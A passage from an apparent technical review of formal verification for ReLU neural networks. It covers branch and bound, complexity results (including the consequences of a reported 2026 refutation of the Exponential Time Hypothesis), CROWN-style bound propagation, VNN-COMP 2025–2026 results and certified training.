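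Tjeng and colleagues therefore focused mainly on the bounds. They first computed rough ones with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions to each unit. If these did not show that a ReLU was stable, meaning always on or always off, they solved a linear program for tighter bounds. A stable ReLU needs no switch.

Stable ReLUs are common when the input set is a small ball around one image. On a digit classifier trained to be robust, verification took Tjeng and colleagues 3.5 seconds per image on average, and the solver explored no cases for at least half the images. When they computed the bounds without restricting the input to the small ball, the average rose to 58 seconds.

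Their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a label, and it could handle some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier, it settled every test image at ε = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. It found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proved the rest robust, so the certified accuracy was exactly 95.62%. No such exact figure had been known before for a classifier of this kind. But the verifier could handle the large networks only because so few of their ReLUs were undecided, and the count of 100,000 is little guide to how a verifier will perform on a wide input set like those of ACAS Xu.

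### Branch and bound

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that these methods, which came from different research communities, are all versions of branch and bound. This algorithm bounds the network's output over the whole input set. If the bound rules out a violation, the specification is proved. Otherwise the algorithm splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again only where the bound is still too loose. It also tests individual inputs, since finding one that violates the specification disproves it and ends the search.

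A designer has to choose how to compute the bounds, how to split, and which case to examine next. In its linear relaxation, Reluplex limits an undecided ReLU's output only by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u. For the example network, this gives y ≤ 4. Planet, a verifier that Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017, adds a slanted upper limit, h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), which gives y ≤ 3. (Tjeng's encoding gives the same bound when its switches may take fractional values.)

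Neither bound proves that y is at most 2.5, so the algorithm has to split the problem into cases. It can start with the first ReLU. If that ReLU is off, y equals h2, which is at most 2, and the case is finished. If it is on, the bound is still 3, so the algorithm splits on the second ReLU and gets a bound of 2 in both remaining cases. The proof needs three final cases, only one fewer than the full four, but in a large network, finishing a case early can avoid checking an enormous number of combinations.

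Another option is to split the input square at x1 = 0. The Planet bound is 4/3 for x1 ≤ 0 and 8/3 for x1 ≥ 0. The second bound is slightly too large for the proof, but splitting that half again at x2 = 0 gives exactly 2.5 on both pieces, which is just small enough. The bounds improve because a smaller input region narrows the range of each ReLU's input.

Bunel and colleagues used this second kind of split and recomputed all the bounds after each one. They chose which input to split by computing a fast, rough bound for each option and taking the most promising. On 188 ACAS Xu problems, Reluplex solved 79.26% within two hours each, and the new method solved 98.40% within one hour. The new method took about 1.8 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 for Reluplex, but needed far fewer cases. Every method they tested performed worse when the specification held or failed by only a small margin.

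Splitting the input ranges suits ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. An image has thousands, and halving the range of one pixel has little effect. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presented a way to split on ReLUs instead, which worked on image networks where earlier methods often failed. Later verifiers kept this general scheme but computed the bounds much faster.

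### Why some networks are hard for every verifier

Katz and colleagues also argued that verification, posed as the question of whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A question is NP-hard if every question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm answers every case of an NP-hard question.

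The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into it. Here the known problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that turns such formulas into networks. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs.

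Each input lies between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. One ReLU represents the clause "A or B or not C" by computing ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause ReLUs, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

Inputs between 0 and 1, however, can make the first output 1 even when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, no choice of true and false satisfies all eight possible clauses on three variables, but if every input is 1/2, each clause ReLU outputs 0 and the first output is 1. The other 2v ReLUs rule out such inputs. For each input x, two of them compute ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), which is the distance from x to 1/2. This distance is 1/2 if x is 0 or 1 and smaller otherwise. The second output is v/2 minus the sum of these distances,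 so it is zero when every input is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. In the eight-clause example, it is 1.5.

The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some input makes the network's first output at least 1 and its second output at most 0. A verifier that could always find such an input, or prove that none exists, in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The benchmark uses 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so the organisers already know the right answers and can use the benchmark to catch faulty verifiers.

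In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) corrected errors in the original proof that verification is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues had used a construction meant to keep the inputs near 0 or 1, but it accepted every value in between. They had also used a counterexample as the short certificate without showing that its numbers could be written briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off state of each ReLU as the certificate. Once those states are known, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. This also shows that verification takes polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, although the time may grow exponentially with that limit.

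Asking whether some input violates the specification is NP-complete, so the opposite question, whether the specification holds for every input, is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the questions for which a "no" has a short certificate, which here is a counterexample. Unless NP equals coNP, some true specifications have no proof short enough to check in polynomial time, which helps to explain why a counterexample is easier to check than a proof.

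Verification remains NP-hard even for some heavily restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange combined the construction's two outputs into one by subtracting the clause ReLUs from the sum of the distances. This output reaches v/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. They also proved hardness for deeper networks in which every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive value or a fixed negative value.

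Verification can be hard even when the input set is small. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that verifying networks with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard for every input set that contains an open region, however tiny, including the small balls used for local robustness. Most ReLUs in a trained network may be stable within a small ball around a photograph, but one could still construct a network that is hard to verify inside that ball.

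### Few inputs, few layers and random noise

The 3-SAT construction needs one input for every variable, so networks with few inputs might still be easy to verify. A single hidden layer of 300 ReLUs with five inputs has at most about 20 billion linear pieces, because 300 flat boundaries divide five-dimensional space into at most that many regions. This is far fewer than 2^300, and a program could check them one by one. In general, for n ReLUs, d inputs and ℓ layers including the output layer, checking them all takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. With one hidden layer, this is n^5 for five inputs and n^784 for the 784 pixels of a small digit image.

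An algorithm might avoid having d in the exponent of n by taking, say, 2^d·n^3 steps, so that each extra input multiplies the time by a constant. Problems with algorithms of this kind are called fixed-parameter tractable. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved that for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, deciding whether a network ever outputs a positive number is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to d. A positive output means that the specification "the output is at most 0 everywhere" fails. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems that researchers believe are not fixed-parameter tractable, so verifying this specification is probably not fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d, even for networks with one hidden layer.

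Depth also makes the question hard, since according to Froese and colleagues it is NP-hard with only one input when the number of layers is unlimited. They also derived more precise lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, where the exponent o(n) grows more slowly than n. Under this assumption, any algorithm needs n^Ω(d) time when the number of layers is fixed and n^Ω(ℓ) time when the number of inputs is fixed, again apart from polynomial factors. Here Ω(d) means at least some constant times d. Going through the linear pieces one by one would then be close to optimal.

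All of these theorems concern carefully built networks, so the hard cases might depend on exact weight values. The simplex method has hard cases of this kind. It can be extremely slow on specially built problems, but a small random change to the numbers makes such problems easy on average, which helps explain why simplex works so well in practice.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers an adversary who picks a network, after which independent Gaussian noise changes every weight and bias. The noisy values are clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded to a fine grid. The paper's theorem assumes that some NP problems have no polynomial-time randomised algorithm with a small chance of error (NP ⊄ BPP). Under this assumption, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial in the network's size, the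 number of bits in its coefficients and the inverse of the noise level for every network the adversary might pick. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer and original weights and biases between −1 and 1, at a noise level of 2^−11, or about 0.0005.

The proof again starts from 3-SAT, but uses a version with a gap, in which it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas where every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian builds a network, with four ReLUs per clause, whose maximum output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. For m clauses, the maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on either side. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it is very likely to stay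 below the margin, and the probability that it changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8).

Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are typically hard to verify. In the theorem, an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added, whereas there is no particular reason to expect training to produce a network that encodes a 3-SAT problem. The theorem does mean that something other than the slight randomness of real weights must explain why verifiers succeed in practice. Stable ReLUs and wide margins explain some of that success.

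### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of ETH, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that it came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Algorithms can therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time.

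The published proofs of the n^Ω(d) and n^Ω(ℓ) lower bounds, which Froese and colleagues published in their latest form seven weeks earlier, start from a false assumption. This also removes the support for their conclusion that going through the linear pieces is close to optimal. The same assumption underlies the proof of an earlier bound by Froese, Grillo and Skutella on the time needed to decide whether a single layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. All of these bounds could still be true, but they would need new proofs.

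NP-hardness and coNP-hardness do not depend on ETH. A running time of 2^o(n) can still be far above polynomial, and P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (2026). Soltanalian's theorem does not depend on ETH either, since it assumes only that NP is not contained in BPP.

The W-hardness theorems also still hold, but they are somewhat weaker evidence of difficulty. They rule out fixed-parameter tractability only if W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. ETH implies that it does, so ETH was one reason to believe this. The refutation of ETH removes that reason but does not show that the belief is false.

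The new algorithm does not automatically give a faster verifier either. The construction above turns 3-SAT problems into networks, so it shows only that a fast verifier would give a fast 3-SAT algorithm. Using the new algorithm for verification requires the reverse translation, from a network to a 3-SAT formula. This translation exists because the search for a counterexample is in NP, but the formula can have many more variables than the network has ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights and biases, and a direct translation would need variables for the binary arithmetic on all of them. A running time of 2^o(n) in that many variables could easily be worse than checking the 2^300 cases of the crudest exact method, which Reluplex already avoids.

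## Computing bounds and splitting cases, from 2018

The hardness theorems don't rule out verifiers that work well on the networks people actually train. Since 2018, most progress has come from reducing the computation each case needs. Reluplex and its early rivals solved systems of linear constraints one case at a time. Newer verifiers compute a bound with a few matrix multiplications. This bound may be looser, so they split more often to compensate. Graphics processors (GPUs) do this arithmetic very fast and can handle thousands of cases at once.

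### Intervals and straight lines

The fastest bounds to compute come from interval arithmetic, which pushes a range of values through the network layer by layer. In the example network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU's input is then between −2 and 2 and its output between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4. The true maximum is 2, and the bound is loose because h1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1, while h2 reaches 2 only when x2 = −1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track which inputs produce each endpoint, so it combines two extremes that can't occur together. In deep networks, this error tends to grow with every layer.

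A straight line keeps that record. One such line is Planet's slanted upper limit on a ReLU's output, h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), where the input z ranges from l to u. With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two ReLUs gives

- y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

The x2 terms cancel, and y is at most 3. Planet's linear program gives the same bound, but this calculation needs only a few additions.

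A lower bound requires a line below the ReLU's graph. The inequality h ≥ α·z holds for any slope α between 0 and 1, but the choice of slope can greatly affect the bound. In the example network, α = 0 for both ReLUs gives y ≥ 0, which is exact, while α = 1 gives y ≥ 2·x1, so the bound is only −2. If y were the input to another ReLU, α = 0 would show that this ReLU is always on, but α = 1 would leave it undecided.

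### Working backwards through the layers

Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues turned this idea into a general algorithm called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). To find an upper bound on an output, the algorithm works from the last layer to the first:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs in the last hidden layer.
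2. Replace each ReLU output with a line. Use the upper line if its weight in the sum is positive and the lower line if it is negative.
3. Each line depends on a ReLU's input, which is itself a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before. Substitute that sum and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain. The result has the form y ≤ a·x + b.
5. Find the largest value of a·x + b on the input set. If each input may move by at most ε from a point x0, this is a·x0 + b plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a.

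In the example, a = (1, 0), b = 2, x0 = (0, 0) and ε = 1, so the last step gives 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. For local robustness, the verifier uses the lower-bound version of this algorithm to bound the score of the original label minus the score of a rival label. If the lower bound is above zero for every rival, no input in the ball can change the predicted label.

To draw the lines, CROWN needs the range of every ReLU's input. It finds these ranges with the same algorithm, starting with the first layer and treating each hidden neuron in turn as if it were the output. Stable ReLUs need no approximation, because their graph over that range is already a straight line.

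An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN, the method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, includes Fast-Lin as a special case and gets tighter bounds by choosing the lower line's slope separately for each neuron. For ReLUs, this slope is usually 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise, because that choice leaves less area between the two lines. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, using different pairs of lines.

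Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr and colleagues derived almost the same algorithm from abstract interpretation, a theory from the 1970s for proving facts about computer programs. They published it as DeepPoly in 2019, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. In abstract interpretation, an analyst runs a program on a description of a whole set of inputs rather than on one input at a time. Each instruction is replaced by a version that acts on descriptions, and its result always includes every value the real program could produce. The final description may also include values the program could never produce, but if every value in it is acceptable, the program is safe for all of those inputs.

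An interval is one such description, and a zonotope is another. A zonotope writes each quantity as a linear expression in the inputs plus some independent error terms. For each ReLU in the example, the usual zonotope rule gives h = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The sum is y = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2, which lies between −1 and 3. Zonotopes give the same upper bound as CROWN here but a worse lower bound than CROWN with slope 0. They are still widely used, partly because they can be computed in a single forward pass through the network.

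### The convex relaxation barrier

None of these methods proves that y is at most 2.5, and choosing better lines would not help. At the point (1, 0), both ReLU inputs are 1 and both true outputs are 1, but the upper lines allow 1.5 for each, so the relaxation allows y to be 3. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −2 to 2, the triangle formed by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ z/2 + 1 is the smallest convex set that contains its graph. So no convex method that treats each ReLU separately, with these ranges, can prove an upper bound on y below 3.

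In 2019, Hadi Salman, Greg Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice, in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that the fast methods of the time all approximated one linear program, which bounds every undecided ReLU with a triangle. They then solved that program exactly, including the separate programs that compute each hidden neuron's range. They did this for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, some trained normally and some trained for robustness. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

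An attack gives an upper limit on a network's true robustness, and a relaxation gives a lower limit. Solving the relaxation exactly did not significantly narrow the gap between them. So the fast methods were already close to the best that this kind of relaxation could do, and the remaining gap came from relaxing each ReLU separately or from attacks that missed some adversarial examples.

The 2026 verification competition gives a rough idea of how much the barrier matters today. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN-style bounds without splitting any cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved 544 specifications in the regular track, compared with 1,982 for the winner. These totals overstate the difference somewhat, because the creators of several benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve.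 On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 specifications that the best tools proved. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 out of 121, so the barrier hardly matters for some networks.

### Tuning the slopes and adding the splits

Splitting overcomes the barrier by removing the approximation for one ReLU at a time. In the example, the two ReLUs have inputs z1 and z2. Branch and bound proved that y is at most 2.5 by splitting on the sign of z1 and then, where z1 is positive, on the sign of z2. CROWN's lines give an upper bound of 2 on y in each of the three final cases, so the proof needs no linear program.

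The verifiers α-CROWN and β-CROWN, both from 2021, reduced the computation needed to bound each of these cases. The Greek letters stand for two sets of numbers that the verifier can adjust.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. CROWN fixes them by a rule, but α-CROWN treats them as variables and improves them by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network. A good slope is often neither 0 nor 1. For example, h1 − z1/2 equals half the absolute value of z1, so it is never negative. Its lower bound is −z1/2 with slope 0 and z1/2 with slope 1, and both can be as low as −1. With slope 1/2, the bound is exactly 0.

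Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop improving the slopes at any point and remain sound. If the ranges of the ReLU inputs are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with the triangle relaxation. α-CROWN can also tune the slopes it uses to compute those ranges, which sometimes gives a tighter bound than the linear program with fixed ranges.

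The β values deal with a weakness of splitting. If a ReLU is assumed to be on, its output equals its input and its input is not negative, but ordinary bound propagation uses only the first fact. Suppose both ReLUs in the example are on and we want the smallest possible y. Then y = 2·x1, and its minimum over the whole square is −2, at x1 = −1. But no point with x1 = −1 belongs to this case, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 must both be at least 0, and so must their sum, 2·x1.

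β-CROWN brings this fact back with multipliers, a standard device in optimisation. Since z1 and z2 are not negative in this case, subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only lower the result:

- y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

With β1 = β2 = 1, the terms on the right cancel, giving the exact bound of 0. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so gradient ascent can adjust them along with the slopes. In a deeper network, the backward pass includes the multiplier for a split ReLU when it reaches that ReLU's layer, which takes little extra computation.

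The split constraints also matter for completeness, because a bound that ignores them may stay too loose even after the verifier has split every ReLU, as −2 does here. The earlier α-CROWN verifier had to call a linear solver when that happened. In *Beta-CROWN*, Shiqi Wang, Huan Zhang and colleagues reported that their method was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

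### Cutting planes and clipping

Another way past the barrier is to add constraints that link several ReLUs. In the example, one such constraint is

- h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

This inequality holds everywhere on the square. The left side is a convex function of the inputs, so we only need to check the four corners, where it equals 2, 2, 0 and 0, the same as the right side. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 2, and the proof needs no split. The single-ReLU lines gave x1 + 2, which is looser by 1 at every point.

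Constraints of this kind are called cutting planes, because they cut impossible values from the relaxation without removing any possible ones. Integer programming solvers have long used them. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, added general cutting planes to bound propagation, again through multipliers. Useful ones are hard to find because the number of possible combinations of ReLUs is enormous. A later method, BICCOS, derives them from cases the search has already ruled out. Suppose the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists with the first ReLU on, the fifth off and the ninth on. Using the switches from the mixed-integer encoding, it can require a1 + (1 − a5) + a9 ≤ 2, which forbids that combination in every other case as well.

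In 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues from the same group, added domain clipping, which discards parts of the input set that can't contain a counterexample. In the example network, a counterexample to "y is at most 2.5" needs y above 2.5. Since y is at most x1 + 2, it also needs x1 above 0.5, so three quarters of the square can be discarded. On the remaining strip, both ReLU inputs lie between −0.5 and 2 rather than between −2 and 2, so the upper line becomes h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, and this completes the proof, again without a split.

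Clipping adds little computation because it reuses a linear bound that the verifier has already computed. It can also use the constraints from earlier ReLU splits to shrink the input set or tighten the ranges of hidden neurons. According to the developers' tool description, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, clipping can reduce both the problem size and the total running time by over 50% when verifying Lyapunov functions represented by neural networks.

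### Splitting inputs or neurons

Bunel and colleagues had already found that splitting the input ranges works for ACAS Xu and poorly for images. Halving one input's range doubles the number of boxes, so halving all five ranges in ACAS Xu produces 32 boxes, while halving all 3,072 in a small colour photograph produces 2^3072, a number with 925 digits. Splitting a neuron always produces two cases, however many inputs there are, and completely removes the approximation for that neuron.

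Input splitting has two advantages when it is computationally feasible. Each piece of the input region is still a box, so the verifier needs no multipliers to describe it. Input splitting also works for any kind of network, whereas splitting a ReLU into "on" and "off" cases relies on the function's two straight pieces. For curved functions, GenBaB, an extension of α,β-CROWN, splits the range of a neuron's input at a chosen point and draws new bounding lines on each side.

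Two of the simplest entries in the 2026 competition illustrate the trade-off. Agate, an early prototype, combined plain interval arithmetic with input splitting. SuperSimple, described above, had much tighter bounds but no splitting. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, Agate proved 85 specifications and SuperSimple 54. On a benchmark of image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs, Agate proved none and SuperSimple proved 21, only four fewer than the best tools. The tools differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results fit the expectation that, with few inputs, computing crude bounds on many small regions works better than computing one tight bound on the whole region.

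Choosing which neuron to split is harder than choosing an input, since a network may have thousands of undecided ReLUs. Verifiers usually estimate how much each split would improve the bound and choose the split with the largest estimated improvement. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, also borrows an idea from programs that solve logical formulas. When a combination of splits leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the combination and avoids it later. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

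### The annual competition

Developers usually test a new verifier on problems and hardware they choose themselves, which makes timings from different papers hard to compare. Since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared the tools directly. The organisers run every tool themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. Each team can choose a machine with a GPU or one with more CPUs. Each problem has a time limit, and the limits for a benchmark (a set of related problems) should total no more than six hours.

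The points for each problem were the same in 2025 and 2026, including the penalty of 150 for a wrong answer. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points. Every benchmark therefore counts equally, whether it contains 12 problems or 1,080. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the extended track consists of the rest.

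In 2025 there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams submitted tools, and one withdrew. The 2026 round had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks and 13 tools, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. These are the regular-track scores of the tools that finished in the top six in 2026:

| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2344.0 |
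| Vibecheck | – | 2278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1055.5 |

α,β-CROWN won in both years, as it has every year since 2021. It combines all the methods of the CROWN family with branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports that it came first on every benchmark in both tracks in 2024. In 2025 it would have come first on every benchmark in the regular track, with a score of exactly 1,600, if the organisers had allowed counterexamples a rounding tolerance of one millionth.

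Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on one design, linear bound propagation on a GPU inside branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues found the same a year later. The convergence is striking because the tools started from different ideas. PyRAT, from the French research centre CEA-List, grew out of abstract interpretation and NeuralSAT grew out of logic solvers, but both now compute fast bounds and split cases.

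The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new entrant that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines zonotopes, slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN, mixed-integer programming and a GPU-based branch and bound. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN and 2,679 for PyRAT. With the help of an AI system, two people therefore came close to the result of a verifier that a larger team had been developing since 2020, although they could build on that team's published methods.

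The scores are less informative about problems outside the competition. Teams with a tool in the 2026 contest proposed 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team had a part in seven of them. Teams also tune their tools for particular benchmarks, which the organisers aim to reduce in future rounds. An engineer who runs a tool on a new network with the default settings may not get the same results.

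The 2026 round also allowed more kinds of specification. Its new file format, unlike the old one, can express statements about two networks or two runs of the same network. For example, a benchmark can now directly include the rule "a larger input never produces a smaller output", which compares two runs. Previously, researchers had to build such comparisons into the network itself.

### What sets the reach of current verifiers

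Reports on verification often give the size of the largest network that a tool has handled. The 2026 results show how little that number means on its own. The last column gives the number of problems that α,β-CROWN settled:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Changes allowed | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, a drone controller | 275 | 6 | ring-shaped regions of states | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of distances, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
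| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 for each pixel value | 123 of 200 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | tiny camera movements | 99 of 100 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | from a single pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of VGG16's specifications, although VGG16 has roughly 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet more than a third of their problems timed out. LSNC-ReLU has only 275 parameters, but just two of the 13 tools could prove any of its specifications.

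The size of the input set explains part of this, because a small set leaves few ReLUs undecided. In the example network, if each input moves by at most 0.2 from the point (0.5, 0), both ReLU inputs stay between 0.1 and 0.9, so both ReLUs are stable and the linear bound is exact. If each input may move by 0.3, both ReLUs become undecided, and the bound is 1.65 while the true maximum is 1.6. On the whole square, the bound is 3 and the true maximum is 2.

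Networks that compute the same function can have different numbers of undecided ReLUs. A ReLU that is always on outputs its input z, which also equals ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c for any constant c. If c lies inside the range of z, both of these new ReLUs are undecided. The Relusplitter benchmark uses rewriting of this general kind to make old problems harder without changing the right answers. The two leading tools still solved all 120 of its problems, but PyRAT solved only 94 and SuperSimple 52.

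Vision transformers pose another difficulty. A transformer weighs pieces of its input against each other, which means multiplying quantities that both depend on the input and passing them through the softmax function. These operations curve in several directions at once, so straight lines fit them less well than they fit a ReLU. The benchmark's networks are already unusually shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The benchmark also excludes images that CROWN could easily verify, which makes it look harder than a random sample would.

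The competition credits another tool, ACT, with proving all 200 transformer problems. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark would seldom expose a tool that wrongly answered "proved", because the benchmark's creators had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples. On a benchmark of larger image classifiers, ACT proved 35 specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

How developers train a network also affects how hard it is to verify. Konstantin Kaulen tested six classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on about 5% of them. For the same kind of network on the same photographs, the timeouts fell from 6.58% to 1.34% when the allowed change rose from 2/255 to 8/255. Each network had been trained for the allowed change it was tested on, and those trained for the larger change were easier to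 verify but much less accurate.

Some of the proofs cover very little of what a network will meet in use. The MetaRoom benchmark addresses a realistic concern, robots whose cameras move, and three tools settled 99 of its 100 problems. But it only allows movements of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than those a camera makes when its robot moves. The ACAS Xu proofs cover far more of the situations that matter, because five numbers describe the whole encounter, while the photographs a camera might take have no comparably short description.

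## Training networks that can be certified, from 2018

Training can greatly affect how hard it is to verify a network's robustness, even among networks of the same size. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared pairs of seven-layer classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 2/255. One network, trained on adversarial examples, classified 73% of the test images correctly under a standard set of attacks. But a modern verifier, with up to ten minutes per image, proved local robustness for only 1.2% of the images it tried. The other network, trained for certification, classified 71% correctly under the same attacks, and the verifier certified 64%.

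*LiST* (2026) points out that the true share of images on which a network is robust lies between the certified share and the share that survives attack. For the first network, that range is 1% to 73%, so it may be robust on most of the images, but nobody can show that it is.

Neither ordinary training nor training on attacks does anything to keep the verifier's bounds tight. A network can end up with large weights of opposite sign whose effects cancel on every real input but not in the bounds. Many ReLUs then stay undecided, and the verifier runs out of time splitting them.

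### Minimising a bound on the worst case

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores badly. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. To make a network robust, we would like to reduce the loss at the worst input in each ball:

- minimise, over the weights, the average over training examples (x, label) of: the largest loss at any x′ within ε of x

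Finding that largest loss is as hard as verification, so training has to use a substitute. Suppose m is 3 on the original image, an attack finds a nearby image where m is 1, and a relaxation proves that m never falls below −1. The loss on the original image is then about 0.05, and the worst-case loss is between 0.31 and 1.31. Adversarial training reduces the lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training reduces the upper bound. The image is certified once the proved lower bound on m rises above zero.

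The lower number can be badly misleading. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 on which a strong attack failed, despite 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network read the digit as a 2.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained on an upper bound from the triangle relaxation of each ReLU. Solving a linear program for every image at every training step would take far too long, so they used the program's dual, a second optimisation problem in which any allowed solution, even one that isn't the best, gives a valid bound on the first. The dual has almost the same form as the backward pass that training already uses to compute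 gradients, so one modified backward pass gives a bound. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, they proved an error rate below 5.8%, a record at the time.

Gowal and colleagues used plain interval arithmetic instead, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Their loss was

- κ × (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

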